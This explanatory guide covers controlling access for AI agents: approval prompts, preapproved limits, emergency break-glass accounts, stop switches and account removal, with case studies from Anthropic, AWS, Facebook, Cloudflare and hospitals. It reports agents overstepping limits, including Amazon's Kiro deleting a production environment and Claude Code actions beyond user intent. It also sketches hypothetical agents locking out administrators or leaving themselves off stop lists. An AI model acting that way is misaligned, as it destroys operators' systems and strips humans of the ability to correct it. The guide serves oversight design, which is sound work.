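By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, then reported 97% in August 2026. This does not prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But users had also found ways to avoid the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

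An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. One weakness of these results is that Anthropic sells the product it was testing. Another is that the testers had no project of their own to lose, so an engineer working on a live database might be more careful. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall during a session, because the testers had equally little to lose at the start.

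The classifier's results also vary with the test. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Anthropic's agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. An approval tied to one operation avoids this problem because nobody has to infer from a conversation what the user meant to permit.

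Anthropic now uses the classifier by default on several of its plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Fewer prompts and preapproved limits

The poor results for human review are a reason to ask for approval less often. A company can ask only before actions with serious effects and set limits in advance for the rest. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions before the agent begins. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. However, they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so these figures do not show that they would notice a dangerous step.

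At the invoicing company, the support agent could make refunds of up to $50 without approval, with a total limit of $100 a day. Suppose it handles 60 refunds a month and 54 are for $50 or less. The support worker would then review about six requests a month, plus any that would exceed the daily limit. A customer who tricked the agent could take at most $100 a day, or $3,000 in a month if nobody noticed. The company accepts that possible loss so that the support worker can give large refunds closer attention.

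Sandboxing can also reduce approval prompts. If the deployment agent tests code in an isolated environment with no route to production, nobody needs to approve each test command. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability, and any need for network access breaks the isolation. They help little with the incident agent's repairs, which must change the production system.

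Limits and sandboxes leave people fewer decisions, but those decisions still need checking. The company could copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally sending an approver a harmless request that is plainly wrong, such as a refund larger than its invoice. If the approver accepts it, the company should find out why before relying on that approval step. The reason may be a confusing screen or too many requests.

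### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour outage that the Financial Times later linked to an AI agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a customer-facing system, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them. AWS would normally have required a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it in this case.

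Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. According to Amazon, the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

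The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. The misconfigured role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro decided to do so. A narrower role would have prevented the damage no matter who chose to delete the environment. Neither account includes the engineer's exact instructions to Kiro, so it is hard to judge whether a person would have made the same choice.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Reviewing only the access would leave another gap, because a colleague could reasonably let an engineer into a production system for an hour to fix a fault without knowing that the engineer's agent would delete the environment. If the deletion itself had required approval, a second person would have considered it first.

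The dispute over AI's part in Amazon's outages continued in March, when Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without Amazon's full incident records.

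### Approval rules for the invoicing company

The company can base its approval rules on the effects it has mapped for each role. Actions that someone can easily reverse need only a limit. Payments, disclosures, irreversible changes and changes of authority need a person's approval, except for small refunds within the daily total. Every approval in the table names the requester, and each works only once except the one for the engineer's role, which lasts 30 minutes. Agents cannot approve anything, and the access system rejects any request from an agent for the last two actions.

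| Action | Who may request it | Who approves it | What the approval fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of up to $50, within $100 a day | Support agent | Preapproved | The gateway enforces both limits |
| Refund of $50.01 to $500 | Support agent, after a customer's complaint | Support worker | Invoice, amount and original card, for 10 minutes |
| Refund over $500, or any refund over $50 that the support worker starts | Support agent or support worker | Administrator | Invoice, amount and original card, for 10 minutes |
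| Restart a server | Deployment agent or incident agent | Preapproved, up to three times a night | The release system enforces the limit |
| Release a new version | Deployment agent | Engineer, by signing the code | That exact version |
| Restore a backup | Incident agent or engineer | Engineer or administrator, but not the requester | Database and backup date, for 15 minutes |
| Correct invoices in the production database | Engineer | Administrator | The "invoice repair" role, for 30 minutes |
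| Send customer records outside the company | Engineer or administrator | The other of the two | Records, recipient and purpose, for one hour |
| Change a role, an agent template or these rules | Engineer or administrator | The other of the two | The exact change, for one hour |

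## Break-glass access in an emergency

Approval rules work only while approvers can sign in. If the invoicing company's identity provider fails at 3 a.m., neither the administrator nor the engineer can approve anything, including the repair. Operators keep break-glass access for such times. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass, which anyone can break, though not in secret. The operator similarly sets up an emergency account in advance, leaves it unused from day to day and investigates every sign-in.

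### When normal administration fails

| Failure | Example at the invoicing company | What the emergency route has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-provider outage | Nobody can sign in to the cloud account | Work without the identity provider |
| Mistaken access policy | A new rule blocks every laptop, including the administrator's | Escape the rule |
| Lost keys | An office fire destroys the security keys | Use a key stored elsewhere |
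| Compromised administrator | A thief takes over the administrator's account and removes the engineer's | Shut out the thief without either account |
| Agent that must be stopped | The incident agent disables every administrator while pursuing an intruder | Stop the agent from outside |

Microsoft's guidance on emergency accounts lists some more ordinary causes of lockout. The last person with full administrative rights may leave the company. Temporary elevation can also deadlock if every administrator has to request their role and only someone with an active role can approve requests, because nobody can approve the first one.

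The invoicing company could reserve break-glass access for cases where no ordinary route will work in time to prevent serious harm, such as a fault that needs both the administrator and the engineer when only one of them can be reached. A slow approver or a forgotten password would not qualify.

### How an emergency account fails with the system

A circular dependency is a loop in which each system needs another one to be working. Suppose the administrator has to repair a setting in the cloud account:

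1. To reach the cloud account, the administrator goes through the access gateway.
2. The gateway relies on the identity provider to sign them in.
3. The browser finds the sign-in page by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book.
4. The company keeps its DNS records in the cloud account.

If someone deletes the DNS records by mistake, the administrator cannot reach the sign-in page, and so cannot sign in to the cloud account to restore the records.

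An emergency account that signs in directly to the cloud provider gets around the first three steps. But its password may be in a password manager that uses the identity provider. Its security key may be in an office whose door lock checks staff badges against that same identity provider. The instructions may be on a website that runs in the broken cloud account. Any one of these dependencies would make the account useless in an emergency.

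To find such problems, the administrator can list everything a person needs between the first phone call and the first repair command, then list what each item needs in turn. The list should end with things like paper, a metal key and a mobile phone network. If any item depends on a system that the account is meant to help repair, the company has to replace that item.

A compromised administrator is a harder case, because someone with full rights over a system can usually delete its emergency accounts too. The company's last resort is then to prove to the supplier that it owns the account, so it should keep the contract, customer number and billing records on paper.

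### Facebook in October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the outage began with routine maintenance on the backbone, the private network linking its data centres. A command meant to measure the network's capacity took down all its connections. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

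Facebook had designed its DNS servers to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, because that normally indicates a local fault. This time every location lost contact at once. The servers were still running, but nobody could reach them to look up Facebook's addresses.

Engineers could not connect to the data centres over the normal network, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook's out-of-band access, a separate connection for managing equipment when the main network fails, was also down, and the company did not explain why.

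Facebook then sent engineers to the buildings. It had made the sites hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify even with physical access, so this took extra time. Communications of the ACM repeats press reports that engineers could not get in at all, while Facebook describes only a delay.

Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is a good reason for strong doors and hardened routers, but it doesn't justify a backup connection that fails along with the main one. The invoicing company could likewise keep its emergency key in a good safe, as long as the safe could be opened without the company's own network.

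### Cloudflare in November 2025

On 18 November 2025, strict sign-in rules similar to those that had kept phishers out of Cloudflare in 2022 slowed the company's recovery from an outage it had caused itself. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the outage to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file then exceeded a limit in the core proxy, the software that handles customers' web traffic, and the proxy began to fail at about 11:20 UTC.

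Cloudflare Access, which checks people's sign-ins before letting them into applications, depended on that proxy. Most new sign-ins failed until 13:05, when engineers switched Access back to an earlier version of the proxy. People who had already signed in were unaffected. Most customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, where they manage their settings, because its login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed. Normal traffic had largely resumed by 14:30, but a backlog of login attempts then overwhelmed the dashboard for almost another hour.

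Cloudflare said in *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan published that December, that its security systems had kept its own staff from the tools they needed. This happened again in a shorter outage on 5 December. Cloudflare also said that customers could not log in to the dashboard unless they had an open session or an API token. An agent with a working token might therefore have gone on changing settings while its administrator could not log in.

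Cloudflare has since changed its emergency access. Previously, only a handful of people could use it, and it covered only some of the tools. The company reviewed which tools its staff need in an outage and built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 people practised using the backup routes.

Cloudflare has not reported how quickly people gained access during the exercise, so outsiders cannot tell how much faster the next recovery would be. Giving more people emergency access also gives attackers more people to target.

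### What Microsoft and Amazon recommend

Microsoft advises every organisation that uses Entra, its identity provider, to have at least two emergency accounts. Its main requirements are:

- The accounts exist only in Microsoft's cloud and do not depend on another identity provider.
- They hold the Global Administrator role permanently, so that nobody has to approve its activation.
- They sign in with a passkey, which Microsoft recommends, or with a certificate if the organisation already has a system for issuing them.
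- They are exempt from Conditional Access policies that block or restrict sign-in.
- Their credentials do not expire, and no automatic process deletes them for lack of use.
- Staff use them only from a designated secure computer.
- Staff check that they work at least every 90 days, and after changes in IT staff or in the organisation's Entra subscriptions.

The exempt accounts still need a second factor, because Microsoft requires multifactor authentication for administrators regardless of the customer's own policies. Either of the two sign-in methods satisfies that requirement. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* conflicts with this by recommending that at least one account be exempt from all multifactor requirements. Operators should follow the Entra guidance, because an account with only a password may not work in an emergency and would be easier to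 steal.

Microsoft also wants emergency accounts to use a different sign-in method from ordinary administrators, such as security keys where administrators use a phone app. The invoicing company's administrators already use security keys, and using certificates for the emergency accounts would add another system to maintain and repair. The company could reasonably use security keys from a different manufacturer for those accounts instead. That would protect it against a faulty batch of keys but not against a fault in how Entra checks passkeys.

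The Well-Architected Framework, Amazon's design advice for cloud customers, instead recommends a separate emergency cloud account with a few local users. In an identity-provider outage, these users sign in to that account with a second factor and switch to roles that the company has already set up in its other accounts. Amazon tells customers to use the root user, each account's original owner login, only for tasks that require it.

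A Microsoft emergency account can do almost anything in the organisation as soon as someone signs in. Amazon's arrangement lets a company limit each emergency role and keep the logs where that role cannot change them. However, it takes more preparation, and the role responders need may not exist.

### Splitting custody

If one person can use an emergency account alone, a thief has to compromise only that person. If everyone has to agree, one person on a flight can block the rescue. A company can compromise by requiring any k of n holders. If each one independently has the same probability p of being available, then:

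P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The same formula gives the chance of theft if p is the probability that a thief has compromised a given holder.

Suppose the company can reach each holder with probability 0.8, and a thief has compromised each with probability 0.05. If either of two holders can act alone:

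available = 1 − 0.2² = 96%

exposed = 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

If any three of five have to act together:

available = 10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94.2%

exposed = 10(0.05³)(0.95²) + 5(0.05⁴)(0.95) + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

| Holders needed | Available | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 96.0% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 0.73% |
| 2 of 4 | 97.3% | 1.40% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |

Requiring three of five holders instead of one of two lowers availability by less than two percentage points and makes theft about 84 times less likely. The invoicing company has only three employees, since the fourth worker is a contractor. It could add its outside lawyer and require two of four, which gives higher availability and a lower chance of theft than one of two. The second holder only has to confirm that the emergency is real and does not need to know how to repair anything.

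The formula assumes that each holder's availability is independent of the others', which is often false. If all five work in one building or use one phone network, a single event can make them all unreachable, and the same event may have caused the emergency. If such an event has a 5% chance of occurring, availability under three of five falls to 0.95 × 94.2% ≈ 89.5%, and adding more holders exposed to the same event could not raise it above 95%.

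Shared weaknesses increase exposure even more. If all five holders keep their part of the secret in the same password manager, and a thief has a 1% chance of breaking into it, the total exposure is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 1.1%, almost ten times the original figure. Holders should therefore keep their parts in different places and have more than one way to contact each other.

The company cannot divide the private key in a security key, but it can divide the device's PIN with secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any two of four holders recover the PIN, a program draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the PIN, and gives each holder one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the PIN. A single point fits a different line for every possible PIN. The real calculation uses arithmetic that wraps around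 like the hours on a clock, so that one point reveals nothing about the PIN. The holders also need the device itself, so a thief who learned the PIN would still have to get into the safe.

### Using the account and replacing its credentials

The invoicing company could put the security key for each of its two emergency accounts in a fireproof safe, with the safes in different buildings. A clean laptop, printed instructions, phone numbers and the program that recombines the PIN would go with each key. In an emergency, the procedure would be:

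1. The person who finds the problem phones another holder. They agree that no ordinary route will work in time, and write down the reason.
2. They tell the remaining holders by phone or text message, since company email may be down or an intruder may be reading it.
3. They open the safe, combine their parts of the PIN and sign in from the clean laptop.
4. One of them works while the other watches, in person or by video call, and notes each change.
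5. They restore ordinary access first, then sign out and make any other repairs through their usual roles.
6. They end the emergency account's sessions, set a new PIN, give every holder a new part and return the key to the safe.
7. Within two working days, someone who did not use the account compares the notes with the logs.

After step 3, at least two people know the PIN, and any of them could later use the key alone if they could open the safe, so the company has to replace the PIN after every use. If the key has been out of their sight, or if an intruder may have controlled the laptop, they should also register a new key and test it before removing the old one. Microsoft recommends changing safe combinations regularly and whenever someone who knows them leaves.

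Every sign-in to an emergency account should trigger an alert. Microsoft describes a rule that searches the sign-in logs for the emergency accounts' permanent identifiers and sends an email and text message if it finds any match. But a thief with a Global Administrator account might switch off the rule before anyone noticed the first message, so the company should also copy the logs to a separate account that the emergency account cannot change. The alert may not arrive during an outage, which is another reason for holders to phone one another.

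Microsoft advises classifying each use of an emergency account as a drill, a real emergency or misuse. The invoicing company's reviewer would also ask why the normal route failed and whether each change was necessary. If nobody can explain a sign-in, the company should replace the credentials for both emergency accounts, because whoever signed in may have found out how it stores them.

### Rehearsals

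An emergency account can stop working without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it. A new policy may block it, or someone may forget the combination to a safe. If the account breaks halfway between quarterly tests, the company will go 45 days without working emergency access. The company should also test the account after every change to its sign-in policies.

Once a year, the invoicing company could have two holders rehearse the whole procedure, not just the sign-in, without using the identity provider, the office network or company email. They would make a harmless change in the cloud account, check that the alert arrived and then undo the change. Microsoft recommends telling the people who monitor security alerts about a test beforehand. Those people should still confirm afterwards that the holders made every sign-in, since a thief could sign in during the test to avoid notice.

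The company can also check its assumption about p by phoning the holders at random hours. If they answer 14 of 20 calls, the best estimate of p is 0.7 rather than 0.8. The chance of reaching at least two of the four holders would then be about 91.6%, and the company might want a fifth holder.

Facebook's experience shows the value and limits of drills. The company had long run "storm" exercises, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It credits these exercises for its smooth restart, when a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. But it had never rehearsed the loss of its entire backbone, the failure that kept its engineers out.

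### When exceptions become routine in hospitals

Hospitals often let staff override the normal access rules for patient records, because a delay could harm a patient. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a hospital where staff used these exceptions so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. The log was too large to check for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or uninformative. According to the University of Waterloo's *My Notes*, a set of reading notes that covers the study, users wrote only 8% of the reasons themselves.

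The records system had one override for real emergencies and another for other legitimate needs that the rules had not anticipated. According to the notes, emergency uses were too few to analyse, so it was the override for other needs that had become routine.

Later figures from Norway show the same pattern. Hystad's master's thesis on access to patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), cites a 2009 study by Røstad of eight hospitals. In one month, their staff used the general override 54,096 times and the emergency override 67 times. Hystad's own data, from a different hospital trust and records system, show that staff used exceptions 33,577 times over two months in 2013, of which 180 were emergencies. The most common reason was routine internal control and quality assurance.

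None of this exactly replicates the 2006 study, but the repeated result makes it unlikely that one badly configured hospital was the cause. The lesson for other operators is to fix the ordinary roles when people keep needing an exception. If the invoicing company's engineer opened the safe every month to correct tax rates, nobody would pay much attention to the next alert. The company would do better to make the "invoice repair" role easier to get.

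A warning may discourage some unnecessary use of break-glass access. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, studied a hospital in Porto that added a warning before staff outside an authorised group could open genetic reports. Between May 2009 and December 2012, these staff made 5,608 attempts and gave up after the warning in 45% of them. The logs do not show how many of those who gave up had a good reason to see the report.

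The Porto system also required users to give a reason, but this was often a formality. One frequent user chose "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" for all 131 overrides recorded over four years. The invoicing company's review should therefore rely on the logs of what people did and treat the stated reason only as a starting point.

### Emergency authority to stop agents

Stopping an agent requires much less access than repairing the service. The invoicing company could create switches that make the payment gateway and the release system refuse all requests from agents, and another switch that disconnects the agents' machines from the network. Each switch would have its own login, which would work without the identity provider and could only operate that switch. The switches would also have to prevent the system that launches agents from starting new ones, or it might replace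 each agent that was stopped. The switches act at the gateways and the network because tokens that agents already hold may keep working at some services for a while.

More people can hold the authority to stop the agents because a thief could do less with it. If any one of the company's four holders could stop the agents alone, the stop switch would be available 99.8% of the time under the same assumptions as before. The chance that a thief had compromised at least one holder would be about 18.5%. That risk would be far too high for an account that can delete invoices, but a false stop would usually only delay refunds and releases and leave the service unmonitored overnight.

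Stopping an agent can still cause damage if it is halfway through restoring a backup. The database should therefore either complete the restore or cancel it cleanly, and the engineer must be able to see which it did.

Stop switches need rehearsal as well. Cloudflare (2025) describes how a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling faulty traffic rules, caused the outage of 5 December. Staff followed the standard procedure when they used it to turn off an internal testing tool, and the switch had worked in earlier incidents. But nobody had applied it to a rule that runs other rules, and a hidden bug made the proxy fail. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. The invoicing company should therefore test stopping each of its three agents in a copy of the service, both while the agent is idle and in the middle of each important task.

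### Whether an agent should hold break-glass authority

The case for giving an agent emergency authority is speed, since an agent is available at all hours and could try a repair within seconds of an alarm. At Cloudflare, an hour and a half passed between the start of the manual investigation and the bypass that let people sign in again.

The benefit is smaller than it looks because an agent depends on other services. The invoicing company's incident agent runs in the cloud account, gets its tokens from the identity provider and may call a language model hosted by another company. An outage in any of these could also disable the agent.

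Speed also helps only if the agent correctly identifies the problem. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a huge attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to fail at the same time. An agent that reached the same conclusion might have locked out the people who could fix the real fault. An attacker could also fake an emergency by writing false log entries.

Suppose the company has two lockouts a year, each minute of a lockout costs $50, and the agent would end each lockout 20 minutes sooner than people could. The agent would save $2,000 a year. If misuse of its authority would cost $1 million, the saving would justify the risk only if the chance of misuse was below 0.2% a year. Even if misuse could happen only during the two lockouts, the chance in each would have to be below 0.1%. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need about 3,000 realistic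 simulated emergencies with no misuse.

A large operator might lose far more than $50 a minute, which would strengthen the case for automation, but it could still get most of the speed without giving an agent general authority. Cloudflare's systems now use the last working configuration where possible if a new one is faulty, and undo bad changes automatically. The invoicing company could apply each new sign-in policy for ten minutes, then have a simple program, with no language model involved, restore the old policy unless the administrator has signed in again and confirmed the new one.

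Agents should not hold break-glass authority, either alone or as one of the holders who share it. An agent working on the incident can still phone the holders, collect logs and suggest commands. If it could also use or change the emergency accounts, one manipulated agent could both cause an emergency and remove humans' independent means of ending it.

### What agents must be unable to change

| Protected item | What could happen if an agent could change it |
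|---|---|
| Emergency accounts, their keys and their roles | An agent that tidies up unused accounts deletes them |
| Policies that exempt those accounts from sign-in rules | A new rule blocks the accounts during an outage |
| The administrator's and engineer's accounts | The incident agent locks out everyone who could correct it |
| Alert rules, alert recipients and stored logs | Nobody learns that someone has used an emergency account |
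| Stop switches and the list of agents they cover | An agent leaves itself or a sub-agent off the list |
| Recovery contacts at the registrar and other suppliers | A supplier sends a password reset to an attacker |
| Emergency instructions and saved copies of access policies | People follow false directions or restore a harmful policy |

An emergency account looks a lot like one that should be removed, because it is privileged, nobody has used it for months, and it may not belong to any one employee. The identity provider has to block its deletion, because a note in the account's inventory record will not stop an agent that has permission to delete accounts.

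The incident agent may still need some power to respond to an intruder. It could be allowed to end one suspicious session, since a real administrator can sign in again with their security key. But in an outage like Cloudflare's, administrators may only have access through sessions that are already open, so the agent should not be able to end all of them.

The company also has to close indirect routes, such as the deployment agent changing alert rules by releasing the code that manages them. It would remove most of these routes by keeping the logs, stop switches and saved policies in a separate cloud account that contains no agent identities and no code that agents release. The engineer should then use each agent's credentials in a test copy of both accounts to try to change every item in the table, first directly and then by releasing code.

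## Removing access when a person or agent stops work

Apart from emergency accounts, which should sit unused for months, most unused accounts are left over from work that has ended, and the operator should remove them. Deprovisioning means removing an identity's accounts, credentials, sessions and permissions. Operators often disable only the account everyone knows about and miss a copied key, a scheduled job or a second agent.

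### Account lifecycle contracts

A contractor's last afternoon is a bad time to start working out which systems they used. The invoicing company can settle this earlier with an account lifecycle contract. This is not a standard term. Here it means a written rule for one account that states who owns it, what starts, changes and ends it, and the deadline and proof for each step. The company might write these two, with deadlines that run from the end event:

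| | Contractor | Deployment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of record | Engineer | Engineer |
| Purpose | Redesign the invoice templates | Test code and release versions the engineer has signed |
| Start | The contractor signs the legal agreement and registers a passkey in person | The administrator approves the template, and the engineer's access tests succeed |
| Change | New task, end date or owner | New task, model, instructions, tool or owner |
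| End | 17:00 on the last day, or dismissal | Replacement, retirement, a missed 90-day review, or an owner who leaves without a successor |
| Removal deadlines | Sign-in within 5 minutes, tokens and sessions within 10, any key the contractor could read within 60 | No new releases at once, current release finished or withdrawn within 15 minutes, identity, tokens and sub-agents within 20, keys within 60 |
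| Transfer of duties | The engineer takes over unfinished changes and any scheduled jobs | A tested successor takes over, or the engineer releases code by hand |
| Proof | A log entry for each step, and an access test by the administrator | The same, and a list of running jobs that includes none from the agent |

The contractor's end date belongs in the identity provider as well as in the document, because personnel systems often leave out contractors and a departure notice may never arrive. If the account expires automatically unless the engineer extends it, forgetting the date locks the contractor out for a morning instead of leaving the account open for months.

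The administrator runs the final test because the engineer removed the access and may miss the same thing again. The engineer owns three accounts besides their own: the contractor's, the deployment agent's and the incident agent's. If the engineer leaves, the company must act on all four accounts, and those three need a new owner before the engineer's last day.

### Changes that should trigger a review

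The permissions on most accounts change several times before the accounts are closed. Suppose the contractor finishes the templates early and the company asks them to improve the payment page. The owner should remove the old permission on the day the new one starts, or record why the contractor needs both. Keeping the old permission is easier, but after a few such changes the contractor can alter most of the product, although nobody decided that they should.

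An agent's job can also change without any change to its account, for example when it gets a new model or a tool that gives it access to another identity. The contract should therefore say what the agent may do while its review is pending. After a change of model, instructions or tool, the deployment agent could keep testing code but not release any until the engineer has repeated the access tests. After a change of task, the engineer would work out its permissions from scratch. If the owner changes, the administrator could act as its temporary owner for a week, then suspend it if no permanent owner has accepted it.

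The company can enforce part of this automatically by having the system that launches the agent compare the model version, the tool list and the hash of the instructions with the approved record, and deny the agent a credential if any differ. This works only if the model's name refers to one fixed version. Some suppliers offer a general name that always refers to their newest model, so the company should specify a dated version and include in the contract the date the supplier will retire it.

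### One removal, step by step

On the contractor's last day, the removal passes through seven steps:

1. The end date in the contract starts the process. For an employee this would usually be an entry in the personnel system, and for an agent an entry in the deployment system.
2. The identity provider disables the contractor's account.
3. The identity provider tells connected applications to disable their own copies of the account.
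4. The identity provider revokes the contractor's tokens.
5. It sends a signal to end any sessions that are still open.
6. The engineer replaces every key that the contractor created or could read.
7. The administrator tests what still works.

The third step often uses SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, a standard way for one system to create, update and remove accounts in another. The identity provider sends the code repository a request that sets the account's "active" field to false. The standard leaves the exact meaning of that field to the application. The repository might block new sign-ins but keep existing sessions and personal tokens working, so the engineer has to test it. Some identity providers also send SCIM updates in batches. If the invoicing company's provider sends them every 40 minutes, an application could accept the contractor's local password for most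 of that time. Applications that nobody has connected through SCIM don't receive these updates.

For the fourth step, OAuth has a standard request for cancelling a token. It works well for refresh tokens, because a program must send them to the identity provider to use them. It works less well for access tokens that carry their own signed details, because a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a cancelled token until it expires. The service can instead check the token with the identity provider at each request, but this takes longer and makes the service depend on the identity provider being available.

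The Shared Signals Framework is meant to fill this gap. The OpenID Foundation approved it as a final specification in 2025. The identity provider is the transmitter, and applications subscribe as receivers. When something important happens to an account, the transmitter sends a signed message that names the account, the event and the time. A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the events, including revoked sessions and changed credentials. An application that receives "session revoked" for the contractor can end their session within seconds instead of waiting for the token to expire.

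The framework standardises the message but not the receiver's response, so an application may log the event and leave the session open. Both sides also have to support the framework, and many applications don't. The transmitter can send a harmless verification message to check that a connection works. The company should run this check regularly, because an absence of messages could mean either that the connection is broken or that there were no events to report.

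None of these steps affects a fixed API key, so the engineer has to replace keys separately. The final test is easiest for an agent. The engineer can save the agent's last token and key, and after the deadline the administrator can use them to send a harmless request to each system. Every request should fail. The administrator can ask a contractor leaving on good terms to try each system during the last call. For a dismissal, the administrator can rehearse the whole removal beforehand with a test account that has the same role, then check the logs afterward for any request accepted after the deadline.

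### What still works at 17:06

Suppose the contractor's work ends at 17:00. At 17:04, a program on their laptop obtains a one-hour access token for the code repository. The identity provider disables the account at 17:05. If the company does nothing else, the contractor's access ends at very different times:

| Route | When it stops |
|---|---|
| New sign-in | 17:05 |
| Access token issued at 17:04 | 18:04 |
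| SSH connection opened at 16:30 | When someone, or a time limit, closes it |
| Nightly job that runs under another identity | When someone cancels it |
| Copied API key with no expiry | When the company replaces it |

The token works for 59 minutes after the account has been shut. A person might make a few dozen requests in that time, while an agent sending one a second could make 3,540. The slowest remaining route sets the removal time:

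removal time = latest of (sign-in, token, session, job, key)

If the engineer replaces the key at 09:30 the next morning and has already closed the other routes, removal takes 16 and a half hours, even though the identity provider's log shows five minutes. A copied key might keep working for far longer in practice, because most organisations do not rotate their machine credentials every 90 days (SANS Institute, 2026).

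An administrator must disable an account before revoking its tokens and sessions, so that the account can't obtain new ones in between. If the administrator had revoked the contractor's tokens at 17:03 and disabled the account at 17:05, the token issued at 17:04 would have remained valid. For the same reason, the company should stop an agent from launching sub-agents before stopping the ones already running.

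A sub-agent can extend access further by exchanging the contractor's token at 18:00 for one that works until 19:00, unless the identity provider checks that the contractor's account is still active or refuses to extend the original expiry time. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can also remain available after access to its source is removed. An agent that has read customers' invoices into its memory can still repeat them after it loses permission to open the database. The company therefore also has to delete the agent's stored memory and working files, apart from what it keeps for its records.

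### The deletion of US government databases

In February 2025, a company that hosted data for US government agencies dismissed twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, during an online meeting. It removed one brother's access in time. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) sets out the prosecution's timeline for 18 February:

| Time | Event alleged |
|---|---|
| About 4:50 p.m. | The company dismisses the brothers and has disabled Sohaib's Windows account and private network connection |
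| About 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb connects and tells him that he still has access |
| About 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb blocks other users from a government database and orders its deletion |
| About 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a production database of the Department of Homeland Security |
| 4:56 to 5:52 p.m. | He deletes about 96 databases in all |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive |

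The databases included investigation files and records of Freedom of Information requests. The indictment also alleges that Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The tool gave advice but did not act for him, so the case concerns a person's leftover access, not an agent's.

Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on 15 April 2026, and his sentencing was listed for 16 December, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* names the company as Opexus and reports that Muneeb has since tried to withdraw his plea. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, illegal possession of a firearm and conspiracy to commit computer fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges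 Relating to the Deletion*. That announcement says the deletions took several hours, whereas the indictment puts all of them within 56 minutes. The indictment's times are more specific, but they are allegations, and neither the plea nor the verdict confirms each one.

Based on those times, Muneeb deleted a database every 35 seconds on average. If the company had cut him off at 5:05 p.m., 15 minutes after the dismissal, he would already have deleted about 15. Even a same-hour deadline would have been too late. Before a dismissal conversation begins, the company has to remove the person's access and someone has to confirm that every removal has worked.

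Sims writes that the company forgot about Muneeb, but the indictment does not explain why he could still connect. The company may have missed his account, or it may have disabled the account and left a connection open. Either way, a test of both brothers' access at 4:50 p.m. would have found the problem in time to act. Narrower permissions would also have reduced the damage, since few jobs can require the power to delete 96 databases without approval.

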